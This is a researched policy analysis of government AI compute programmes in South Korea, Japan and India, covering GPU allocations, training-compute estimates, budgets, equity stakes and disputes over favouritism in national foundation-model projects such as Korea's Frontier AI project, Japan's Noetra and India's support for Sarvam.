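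Adapting an existing model takes far less compute. For example, further training an open model with 30 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens of Korean medical text needs 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight B300s could do in about half a day. The model's parameters and training values would take up around 360 gigabytes of the more than two terabytes of GPU memory in a single server. A team could run dozens of such experiments in 43 days if it had the text ready when it got the GPUs.

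The largest regular allotment in the first call was 128 B200s for 12 months. A team that kept them busy all year could reach 2.1 to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least as much as the operation count for A.X K1, but it would need a year instead of 73 days. Few applicants got anything near the maximum.

### The plan for 2027

NIPA plans to lend 16,832 GPUs from the two purchases in 2027, equivalent to 23,688 B200s. The B300s enter regular service in January, and the Vera Rubin chips follow in March and June. Judging by the total, the cloud companies keep about a third of the second purchase, compared with a fifth of the first.

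The GPUs go to the foundation model contest, the ministries' national AI projects, and research and development by companies, universities and institutes. How NIPA divides them matters more than the total. It could support about 620 projects with 27 GPUs each or 16 teams with 1,000 each, but Korea may not have 16 teams that could use that many well. A single run can't use all the GPUs because they are in five companies' data centers.

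## South Korea's Frontier AI project: 10,000 GPUs for one effort

With the Frontier AI project, MSIT wants to give one company or consortium about 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, ten times as many as each finalist in the foundation model contest gets. The state would invest about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in exchange for shares, and private investors would have to match it.

### Why 1,000 GPUs per team seemed too few

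MSIT began to doubt whether the contest was large enough in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos. The ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June. On October 2, Vice Minister Ryu said they had agreed that Mythos moved the competition to a different level, according to ZDNet Korea's transcript of his briefing. He concluded that a country giving each firm 1,000 GPUs would struggle to keep up with frontier models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

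Ryu had also asked whether the contest's teams could catch up if the state gave each of them more GPUs, or whether Korea had to "pool all available resources and concentrate them". Participants in the contest told him that competing at the frontier "would require an approach like the frontier AI project" (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Ryu added that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated and caused public controversy.

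The participants know better than anyone what they couldn't do with their allotments. But they also stood to gain from a much larger programme, since each could hope to lead or join the winning consortium. So their answer is better evidence that the contest was too small than that a single winner should get everything.

The table separates the two questions. Its figures are based on an assumed peak of about 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second for a Vera Rubin chip, a little under twice the speed of a B200, and on the assumption that developers achieve between 23% and 40% of peak, as in the earlier examples.

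| GPUs available for one run | Training compute in six months |
|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s (one contest finalist) | 0.8–1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3,000 B200s (all three finalists' GPUs, linked) | 2.4–4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3,333 Vera Rubins (a third of the new chips) | 4.8–8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 Vera Rubins (all the new chips, linked) | 1.5–2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The winner of the new project could use about 18 times as much compute as a contest finalist. A factor of six comes from more and faster chips, and a factor of three from giving them to one developer instead of three. If the state divided the new GPUs among three teams, each would still have about six times a finalist's compute, but none could train the largest model the hardware allows.

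Concentration also requires MSIT to pick the right developer at the start, and its record on this is mixed. If it had given all its GPUs to one team in 2025, it would almost certainly not have chosen Motif, whose model later got the best benchmark score.

### The target and the budget

Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with American companies that have enormous capital. He thinks Korea could build a model nearly as good as the best Chinese open models with about 5 trillion won from the state and a corresponding private investment. He considers a percentage target like the contest's 95% too vague for the new project and is discussing a more specific goal with experts, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

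The compute looks adequate for this. A budget of 1.5 to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is only about a sixth to a quarter of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but it is more than Anthropic says it used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Motif 3 achieved a high benchmark score with only 768 B200s, which suggests that methods also matter a great deal. But Chinese developers will also have improved their models by the time a Korean one is ready.

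A Korean model that only equals Chinese open models would add little capability, because companies can already download the weights of those models. The ministry defends the target on national security grounds. Ryu describes the future model as a strategic asset, and 강 (2026), in *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*, notes that MSIT had long given security as a reason for building one. This argument is reasonable for defence or critical infrastructure, where a ministry may not trust a model that it can't trace back to its training data, but much less persuasive for a firm that wants a cheap chatbot.

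The September budget proposal contained three items for the project, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

| Item | Amount (won) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin class | 3.85 trillion |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data | 800 billion |
| Support for AI researchers | 25 billion |
| Total | 4.675 trillion |

This total probably explains why some reports give the project's budget as 4.6 trillion won and others as 4.7 trillion. The GPU money comes to 385 million won per chip, about 80% more than the average in the government's 2026 purchase budget, and presumably covers servers and networking as well as the chips.

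The data is expensive too, at 0.8 won per token, or nearly $600 per million tokens. SK Telecom had about twice as much text for A.X K2 as it could use, so Korean developers don't lack ordinary text. At this price, MSIT probably has in mind licensed material or examples written by specialists, which aren't on the open web.

### The dispute over favouritism

Science minister Bae told parliament on October 23 that MSIT had first considered giving the Frontier AI project to the two companies that win the foundation model contest. Because the project would provide at least 10,000 GPUs instead of about 1,000, he expected accusations that the state was favouring particular companies. The ministry therefore decided to hold a new open call and to buy shares instead of giving grants, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

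These changes address part of the problem. An open call gives Naver Cloud, Motif and companies that never entered the contest a chance to compete, and shares give the public something in return for its money. But the winner still gets far more compute than any other developer the state supports.

The contest's two winners may also keep an advantage. Ryu says they have legitimate expectations that the state should respect, and MSIT is considering giving them an incentive or priority in the selection. He also says this must not distort how resources are allocated, and that MSIT has to be fair to an outside company with better technology. A preference large enough to reward the winners would probably sometimes lead MSIT to reject a better applicant.

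Park Jeong-ha, a legislator from the opposition People Power Party, expects the project to involve a company with 16 trillion won in capital, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He warned that this could amount to a monopoly privilege for a particular group and asked whether the government would pressure companies into providing the 11 trillion. Bae replied that the ministry had not decided whether to create a special purpose company.

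Park also complained about the records. On October 6 he asked who had decided to spend so much money, and where. Bae said that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the budget authorities. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의* reported that some minutes had not been written up because the project was still at the stage of collecting ideas. On October 23 Bae said that MSIT had handed over every official record and that some meetings had no minutes, and he denied that the president had ordered the project.

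Park wanted to see the draft budget that the ministry had reportedly sent to the budget authorities on May 29. Bae said that those authorities opposed releasing it because no ministry had ever given parliament such a draft, but that Park's office could inspect it.

Park offered no evidence that the government had a particular company in mind, and a large budget doesn't prove favouritism. He has a much stronger case for requesting records, because MSIT sent in its draft more than two weeks before it finished consulting companies and experts. The draft may have contained only a provisional sum, and ministries often have to budget before they settle the details. But without minutes, nobody outside the government can check whether the consultation shaped the project or was used to justify it.

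### What the state gets for its shares

The state can reassign the GPUs it lends to a contest team, but as a shareholder it can't reassign any chips the Frontier AI company buys, because the company owns them. If the company fails, its creditors have to be paid before the state gets anything back. In return, the state can earn money from dividends or by selling its shares. Nam reports that the ministry chose equity so that the public could eventually share in the returns.

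The state also finds it harder to stop funding a struggling company. Bae told parliament that the project's failure could have serious consequences for the economy and industry as a whole. A minister who believes this may well put in more money instead of accepting the loss. MSIT would also own part of one developer while allocating GPUs to that developer's competitors.

How much control the state gets from its shares depends on how much private investors contribute. Ryu has spoken only of a "corresponding" private investment. If that means an equal sum and everyone pays the same price per share, the state would own half of a new company. With Park's figures, it would own 31%, about the same as the public stake in the National AI Computing Center. A half stake would let the state block changes to the company's articles of association, but a 31% stake would not if all shareholders vote. A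 company with a private majority might also be exempt from parliamentary audit, as MSIT argues the computing center is.

An investment of this size would change who owns a startup. Suppose investors value a startup at 1 trillion won and its founders own 40%. If the state and private investors each put in 4.7 trillion won for new shares, the company is worth 10.4 trillion won and the founders' share falls to less than 4%. The founders would no longer control the company, though it would be much larger. The government could limit their loss of control by buying non-voting shares, but the private investors would probably want voting rights.

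The controlling shareholder of a large company has less risk of losing control. If the state put 4.7 trillion won into a company worth 20 trillion, it would own about 19%, and the controlling shareholder could usually stay in charge. The company could raise the matching money from its own cash or from its affiliates.

A special purpose company would avoid diluting a startup's founders, because the state would invest in the new company rather than in the startup. The startup's share of the new company would depend on what it contributed. If it mainly contributed engineers and methods, the partners would have to agree on what these were worth and whether the startup could use the finished model in its own products. Founders who gave up their best engineers for a small stake might be worse off than if they had not joined.

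### The matching requirement

Ryu says startups with the right technology must have a fair chance to take part, but the matching rule makes this difficult. An equal match would be about 200 times what Motif had raised by September 2026. No Korean startup is likely to raise that much alone, so most could enter only as partners of a conglomerate or a large financial investor.

Asking for private investment makes the public budget go further, and investors who risk their own money have a reason to reject a weak plan. They have less reason to do so if they contribute mainly to stay on good terms with the government, which was Park's worry. Asking for private investment also favours applicants with capital over applicants with good models, and the contest showed that these may not be the same applicants.

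Several details could make the rule easier or harder for startups. If MSIT lets applicants count GPUs they already own, companies with big data centers will have an advantage. If investors can pay in stages, a startup could raise part of the money after showing some results. Ryu said in October that the ministry had not yet seriously examined whether to allow foreign investment. A ban on foreign investment would hurt startups most, because they often have to look abroad for large investments, as Motif did with Nvidia.

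Large companies were not necessarily eager either. In a mid-October opinion column, *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, 유 (2026) complained that it was still unclear what participants could expect in return. A telecoms company that already trains its own models might prefer to spend several trillion won on GPUs it fully controls.

### The budget vote and the call for bids

The money comes from the Future Response Fund, a new fund meant to even out swings in tax revenue and pay for long-term investments. Its account for growth industries can give grants, make loans and buy shares. The opposition objected that the fund gave the government too much discretion over spending. Under the parties' final deal, the government can change up to 20% of the fund's plans without a parliamentary vote, down from 30%, according to iNews24.

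Parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2 with 181 votes in favour, 34 against and 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The vote covered the whole 825 trillion won budget, so it is a poor measure of support for the project. Parliament cut the fund's spending from 45.4 to 39 trillion won, largely by moving 11 programmes, such as child and marriage benefits, to other accounts (이데일리, 2026, *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관*). The Frontier AI money appears to have survived, since the final budget provides 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent to build a top-tier model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

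Some in the industry fear that smaller firms will get little of the larger AI budget. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI company ThinkforBL, told 김 that a government in a hurry for results might concentrate its money on big companies and institutes. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, asked the state to publish its criteria for distributing GPUs early and to reserve some for small firms and university labs.

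MSIT planned to call for bids as soon as parliament approved the budget and to choose a recipient as early as February 2027. The third stage of the contest runs until the end of January, with the final evaluation due in mid-February. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would therefore have to prepare bids for the new project while still competing in the contest, and before they knew whether winning it would give them any preference. An expert who had served on a contest panel told 이 that the overlap was bound to confuse them.

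When Ryu presented the timetable in October, the ministry had not yet settled the selection criteria, the lead company's role or the form of the investment. The Korea Development Bank also has to review the investment, and Ryu expects that review to take considerable time. The company behind the National AI Computing Center launched nine months after its last tender opened, even though that project had only one bidder and far less public equity. MSIT may name a winner in February, but the company will probably get its money and chips much later.

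The project will also need somewhere to house its GPUs. At 2.7 kilowatts per chip, the average planned for Haenam, 10,000 GPUs would need 27 megawatts. Vera Rubin chips would need more, because they use more power than the B200s assumed in that plan. If the project waits for Haenam to open in late 2028, its GPUs will fall much further short of what frontier models need.

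## Japan: compute subsidies for many developers, then a large national project

Japan first supported many developers and then put far more money into one effort, much as South Korea is doing with its Frontier AI project. Since February 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has paid part of developers' cloud bills through GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge. In June 2026 the ministry promised 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) for the first year of a national model project. Noetra, a new company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, leads the project. GENIAC continues, but its fourth cycle has a budget of only about 10 billion yen.

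### How GENIAC pays for compute

Developers in GENIAC rent GPUs from cloud companies, and METI's funding agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), pays part of the bill. It covers half of the eligible costs for large companies and two-thirds for smaller ones, including startups, according to the guide for the fourth cycle, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026). Large companies can claim only for compute and data preparation, while smaller ones can also claim for outsourcing, supplies and some travel. NEDO does not cap the amount a single project can receive.

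A developer has to find its GPUs before it applies. METI asks for the amount of compute, the rental period, the price and the state of talks with the provider. METI officials assess the proposals first, and NEDO then reviews them with outside experts. They look for new ideas, ambitious and measurable targets, experience with large numbers of GPUs and good results in earlier rounds. Applicants get extra points for promising their staff a pay rise and for testing the model with a user company during the project, with more points if that company is abroad.

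NEDO selects the winners in private, but it publishes the experts' names with the results and tells rejected applicants why they lost. In South Korea, one of Motif's competitors argued that naming experts would make it impossible to use them again. NEDO's practice suggests this problem is manageable, at least in a larger country.

Support normally lasts six months. Developers that train a model from scratch and test it with users can ask for up to a year. In return, recipients have to share what they learned, for example in a technical blog or a talk, and publish the results of any user tests as far as they can. They keep the intellectual property and don't have to release their data, code or model. These terms suit companies that train on customers' confidential data, but other developers can't count on being able to use the resulting models.

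The fourth cycle's budget averages 625 million yen for each of the 16 projects in METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). Because the subsidy covers two-thirds of costs, an average project could spend about 940 million yen ($5.8 million). At $6.80 per B200 hour, the price implied by the Korean contest, that would buy about 855,000 GPU hours, almost exactly what SK Telecom planned for the A.X K2 training run. An average recipient could afford one fairly large run if it spent nothing on data or experiments.

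The developer would have to pay about 310 million yen itself. That is a third of the price, compared with about 12% for a startup in Korea's government pool. The higher share should discourage developers from leaving GPUs idle, but some capable startups won't have the money.

The first cycle was more rigid. Under METI's rules from early 2024, developers took a fixed number of GPU servers for the whole period and paid for them whether they used them or not. A plan to use 30 servers for only the first month was ineligible, though a plan to use 30 throughout was allowed. By the third cycle, METI told developers to make their own arrangements with providers. This suits large training runs better, because a developer can rent many GPUs for two months instead of a few for six, but a small company has to negotiate alone.

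### Who received support

The government set aside 29 billion yen in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 to help promising developers pay for compute and to test ways of sharing companies' data, according to METI slides from 2024. METI supported 20 developers in the second cycle, which ran from October 2024 to April 2025.

Many of the smaller recipients work on specialised models. In the second cycle, AIdeaLab planned to build video generators, AiHUB planned models for the anime industry, and EQUES planned language models for pharmaceutical work, according to METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program*. ABEJA worked on making models smaller, and returned in the fourth cycle to build an agent for car maintenance with IDOM, according to PR Times' *ABEJA Selected for Fourth Phase of NEDO's 'GENIAC' Project* (2026). The self-driving startup Turing (2026)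 has won support four times, most recently under a part of GENIAC for robot models.

Large companies took part too. Fujitsu used its award to develop language models for logical reasoning (Fujitsu, 2024). The internet company Rakuten joined the third cycle to build a lightweight Japanese model with a better memory for long interactions, according to RCR Wireless News' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*. Both could presumably have paid for this work themselves, so the subsidy probably changed less for them than for a startup.

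GENIAC also doesn't require developers to train their models from scratch, the requirement that eliminated Naver Cloud in Korea. The cloud company Ubitus planned an East Asian language model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is the same size, so Ubitus probably meant to adapt it. That would leave Ubitus dependent on Meta for its next base model.

Neither METI nor NEDO appears to have published a systematic evaluation of GENIAC. In December 2025, NEDO (2025) invited bids for a study of how Japan should develop foundation models and how to get the most out of the programme. Bidding closed on January 26, 2026, and the fourth cycle opened the next day, so the study came too late to shape that cycle. Repeat awards show that reviewers liked a developer's earlier work, but not whether the developer would have done the same work without public money. NEDO could find out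 by comparing recipients with rejected applicants. All applicants already agree to let the government use their information to assess its policies.

### ABCI and the subsidised clouds

METI has also paid for the GPUs themselves. The AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) is a supercomputer at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state research institute. The fiscal 2023 supplementary budget provided 40 billion yen to expand AIST's computing power from 0.8 to 4.25 exaflops, or up to 8.5 for generative AI. If the 4.25 and 8.5 figures refer to 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, the planned capacity was equivalent to about 4,300 H200s.

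ABCI normally limits how many jobs a user can run at once and for how long, to keep the queue short. These limits rule out large training runs, so ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program* lets developers of large models reserve more servers. They have to buy the computing time, which ABCI gives out free in its Grand Challenge programme. They can't use a GENIAC grant to buy it, because METI excludes compute from public research institutes. A developer therefore has to choose between ABCI and a subsidised private cloud.

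Private cloud companies received much more than AIST. The same budget gave them 116.6 billion yen from an economic security fund for computing equipment. Japanese companies depend heavily on American clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, and the government hopes to strengthen domestic ones, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Japanese government to fund new AI supercomputer*. Cloud companies submit an investment plan, METI approves it and NEDO pays the subsidy. The cloud companies own the machines and sell time on them to customers, although METI wrote in its slides that promising developers should have priority.

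The state can pay towards the same GPU twice, first when a cloud company buys it and again when a GENIAC developer rents it. Subsidizing both makes some sense, because subsidizing only renters could just raise prices when GPUs are scarce. But GENIAC doesn't seem to reserve its money for domestic clouds. Developers that pay in foreign currency give an expected exchange rate on the application form, so some of the subsidy can probably go to American providers.

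### Noetra and its 27,500 GPUs

In March 2026 NEDO invited bids to develop one national foundation model for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The call, NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), offered up to 383.4 billion yen for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. Applicants had 29 days to apply and had to bid for the whole project.

These terms favoured a group that had already formed. By April, SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each held more than 10% of a new company that planned to apply, according to Adnkronos' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. The company, now called Noetra, won together with AIST. It is unclear whether anyone else applied.

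On June 30, METI announced 387.3 billion yen for the first year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. The often-quoted figure of 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) is the most the state expects to pay over five years. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the later funding depends on progress. Even so, commitments on this scale help explain why the United Arab Emirates and Japan make up nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment in the CNAS index.

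Noetra began full-scale research in July with 44 investors, including Japan's largest banks, steelmakers, the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, and several companies that build AI models. One of those AI companies, Tokyo-based Preferred Networks, also lends engineers to Noetra. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, previously built language models at SoftBank. He calls the project a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI, according to *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* (Stan, 2026).

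Noetra plans to start with GPUs from Japanese providers and then build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs. Construction should begin in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. The site is in Sakai, near Osaka, where SoftBank is turning a former Sharp display factory into a data center. With the same assumed chip speed as for Korea's Frontier AI project, six months of training at 40% of peak would give

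27,500 × (4 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (15.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At the 23% implied by SK Telecom's figures, the total would be 4 × 10²⁶. That is between two-fifths and three-quarters of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and nearly three times what Korea's 10,000 GPUs could provide. But a run that started when the cluster opened would finish around the end of 2028. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leading models will by then use about 37 times as much compute as Astra, and Noetra's run would use only 1–2% as much as they do.

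Noetra's narrower aim makes this less of a problem. 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan is finding it harder to catch up in fields such as cyber defence and has chosen to specialise in manufacturing. Noetra's investors own factories and the data from them, which American developers can't collect from the web. It is still unknown whether this data can make up for a large shortage of compute.

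The first-year funding comes to about 14 million yen ($87,000) per planned GPU. Korea has budgeted more than three times as much per chip for its Frontier AI project. At the Korean price, Noetra's GPUs would cost about 1.3 trillion yen, more than Japan's five-year contribution. The two governments may be counting different equipment, but if the Korean figure is realistic, Noetra's investors will have to pay for a large part of the cluster.

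### What the state gets in return

NEDO will own the intellectual property in the main model, whereas Korea plans to take shares in its own developer. If Noetra fails, NEDO should still have whatever the company has built. NEDO has promised to offer the weights widely to Japanese developers because it regards the model as infrastructure that no single company should control. Researchers in the work led by AIST will keep their intellectual property rights, as is usual.

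Noetra plans to release a language model by March 2027, build a model for text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and add an understanding of physical space by fiscal 2030. Outside experts will review the project every year and can recommend changing its goals or ending it, according to NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*.

The reviews may have less force than this suggests. NEDO's first contract with Noetra runs to March 2028, three months before the new cluster opens, so the experts will have to judge the project on models trained with rented GPUs, after Noetra has spent heavily on construction. Stopping then would leave Japan with an unfinished data center. NEDO also plans to revise the performance measures every year, which is sensible in a fast-moving field but makes it easier to lower a target that Noetra is about to miss.

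SoftBank has a conflict of interest in the project. It is one of Noetra's largest shareholders, and its chief executive says it will provide the project with AI infrastructure. Some of the public money will probably go to SoftBank as payment for computing or data center space, and as a shareholder it can influence how much Noetra pays. Samsung SDS has a similar conflict in Korea's National AI Computing Center.

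### Developers outside Noetra

Noetra receives about 39 times as much public money in its first year as all 16 projects in GENIAC's fourth cycle combined. A startup that wants to sell a general Japanese language model will find it hard to compete with Noetra, especially if Noetra offers its weights cheaply or for free. The startup may also lose engineers to Noetra, which can pay them more and give them far more GPUs.

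Developers of specialised models could benefit. A company like ABEJA could adapt Noetra's model for car mechanics instead of relying on an American or Chinese one. The winning proposal, summarised in NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, includes a promise to publish weights within Japan while the project is still running, so these companies shouldn't have to wait until 2031. But they will switch only if the model is good, and they can already download strong Chinese models.

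Companies and engineers outside Noetra also have some opportunities. NEDO gave bidders extra points for assigning important work to smaller companies, and it wants Noetra to let good engineers from elsewhere join partway through the project. GENIAC still supports Noetra's rivals, including those in the same field. In May 2026, NEDO opened another call for proposals to develop robot models (NEDO, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）【GX】」の公募要領*, 2026).

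Even some of Noetra's investors don't want to depend on it. The Tokyo startup Sakana AI, which holds a stake, has begun work on its own foundation model, Sawara, for factories, government offices and defence. According to *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026), the company hopes to release a small version in early 2027, at about the same time as Noetra's first language model. Few other Japanese startups could afford to do the same without a grant.

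## India: subsidised GPU hours and selected model builders

India pays part of developers' cloud bills, as Japan does through GENIAC, but it first makes cloud companies compete on price. Its programme, the IndiaAI Mission, belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and has a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion at the early 2025 rate of about 86 rupees to the dollar. Private data center companies own nearly all the GPUs. By March 2026 they had enrolled 38,231 GPUs in the programme, according to Lokmat Times (2026), almost three times as many as South Korea had in service that autumn. Users had taken up only about a fifth of India's enrolled GPUs.

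Startups and researchers book GPUs through an online portal, mostly in small amounts. A few chosen developers get far larger allotments to train foundation models. The best known is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup that received 4,096 H100s for six months. MeitY is also setting up a cluster of 3,000 GPUs for sensitive uses, according to *India AI Stack* (2026), a paper from the government's Press Information Bureau.

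### How bidding sets the price

Companies bid an hourly price for each type and number of GPUs, such as one H200 or a server of eight. According to NeGD (2025), MeitY's digital government agency, the lowest bidder in a category joins the programme first, and the others can join if they match its price. Membership lasts 36 months. IndiaAI pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill, and the user pays the rest. The companies buy the chips and lose money when nobody rents them, so the government can announce a large number of GPUs without paying for most of them.

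In February 2025, MeitY told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that bidders had proposed 18,693 GPUs at an average of 115.85 rupees an hour, 42% below market prices. In March, it told the house that only 14,517 were on offer at the lowest bids. Some companies had apparently not accepted the winning price.

IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists the official prices for March 2026. The per-GPU prices below are one-eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server, except for the L4, a small chip for running models, which users can rent individually.

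| Chip | Rupees per GPU hour | After a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 323 | 194 |
| AMD MI300X | 177 | 106 |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 153 | 92 |
| Nvidia H200 (SXM) | 141 | 84 |
| Nvidia L4 | 45 | 27 |

Separate bidding for each category produces some strange prices. An H200 costs less than an H100, although it is newer and has more memory. Four H200s cost 1,020 rupees an hour and eight cost 1,125, so a developer who needs only four saves little by renting four instead of eight.

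Ministers often quote a price of about 65 rupees an hour. This is probably close to the average after the subsidy, since 60% of 115 rupees is 69, but an H100 costs more. At the full subsidy, a startup pays a little over $2 an hour for a B200, which is cheap by world standards but nearly three times what a Korean startup pays for one from the government pool.

### Booking through the portal

Startups, small companies, government bodies, students and researchers can all apply. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a startup needs official recognition and some experience with AI, and a researcher needs an h-index of at least five (five papers with at least five citations each) or equivalent citations. Takshashila, a Bengaluru think tank, suspects that such requirements are one reason for the low use.

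The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU hours. Larger ones go to a committee, which takes them from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month, according to IndiaAI. An applicant who just misses the 25th therefore waits about six weeks. Approval lapses if the user doesn't start within 30 days.

With 5,000 GPU hours, a user could run a server of eight H100s for 26 days, for about 460,000 rupees ($5,300) after the subsidy. At 40% of peak speed, this provides 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is a sixth of the compute needed to train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, but more than enough to adapt an existing model.

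*India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a cloud consultant, Abhijeet Kate, who complains that a seven-day cap on leases makes even adapting a model risky. A startup whose run takes ten days has to stop, save its work and hope to get another server. Kate also says that more than 60% of the startups asking for access want GPUs to run models for customers, and that these companies need stable prices for much longer than a typical contract.

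By July 2026, IndiaAI had supported 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Sarvam's allotment alone is almost twice that, so the official total probably leaves out at least some of the large awards. Government bodies are the biggest group of users, with 78 of the 190 projects approved by March. Startups and small companies had 46.

### The chosen developers

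MeitY chose Sarvam first, in April 2025, from 67 applicants, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The call eventually drew more than 500 proposals, 43 of them for large language models. According to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), MeitY added three startups in May, Soket, Gnani and Gan. A second group of eight brought the total to 12, and by July 2026 the ministry had identified 20 proposals. India has kept adding developers, unlike Korea, whose contest narrows its field every six months.

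Fewer than half of the 20 proposals seem to have led to GPU subsidies. The news site ThePrint examined 304 approvals on the portal up to October 8, 2026, and found that nine model builders had received 16 approvals worth 10.58 billion rupees (cited in Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, 2026). If Sarvam's 2025 award was one of these, the other 15 average about 640 million rupees each. At H100 prices, that would cover the full cost of 4.2 million GPU hours, about as many as a Korean finalist gets, or 40% of the cost of 10 million.

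The amount of support for individual teams other than Sarvam is harder to establish. AI Tech Connect, a small website, puts support for BharatGen, a university consortium led by IIT Bombay, at 9.89 billion rupees. That figure must include more than compute subsidy on the portal, because otherwise BharatGen and Sarvam together would have received more than ThePrint's total for all nine teams. The rest may be research funding.

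### What Sarvam's GPUs were worth

Sarvam got its H100s from the data center company Yotta. Over six months, the allotment comes to

4,096 GPUs × 182.5 days × 24 hours ≈ 17.9 million GPU hours

The bill was 2.47 billion rupees, of which the state covered 987 million, according to an August 2026 analysis on the website veda.ng, which relies on press reports. The total works out to 138 rupees per GPU hour, close to the official monthly rate of 134, so it evidently covered all the GPUs for the full period.

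In Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw gave the world price as $2.50 to $3 per GPU hour. At that price, the allotment had a market value of

17.9 million GPU hours × $2.50 to $3.00 ≈ $45 million to $54 million

The tender documents list a market price of 456 rupees an hour for one version of the H100, which would put the value of the allotment much higher, at $95 million. But this is the list price for renting a single chip by the hour, and a customer renting 4,096 would pay less.

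The actual bill was about $29 million and the subsidy about $11.5 million. The low price set by the bidding saved Sarvam $16 million to $25 million, more than the subsidy did. If Yotta could have rented the chips out at world prices, it bore more of the cost of supporting Sarvam than the state did.

Under the same assumptions as for the Korean finalists, the GPUs could perform 1.5 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice as much as 1,000 B200s could in the same period. India therefore gave one startup more compute in 2025 than Korea now gives each finalist, even though India's programme has a reputation for spreading GPUs widely.

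### Debentures instead of a grant

In return for the subsidy, Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, loans that must later be converted into shares. The government expected to own 1–2% of the company after the conversion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*, which cites The Economic Times. An official told The Economic Times that the state had to capture some of the value its support creates. The contracts are not public, and it is unclear whether the conversion has taken place.

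The reported stake is larger than the subsidy alone would explain. At Sarvam's June 2026 valuation of about $1.5 billion, the $11.5 million subsidy would convert into less than 0.8% of the company. Either the debentures convert at a discount, as such instruments often do, or they cover more than the 40% subsidy. Debentures for the whole $29 million bill would convert into 1.9% at that valuation.

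Accounts of the subsidy rate conflict in a way that fits the second explanation. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the state would pay all compute costs for foundation models and 40% for other work. PIB's 2026 paper puts the subsidy at up to 25%, through a mix of grants and equity. If Sarvam received the 40% rate and had to pay the other 60% itself, it owed $17 million, about two-fifths of the $41 million that AI Tech Connect says it had previously raised from investors.

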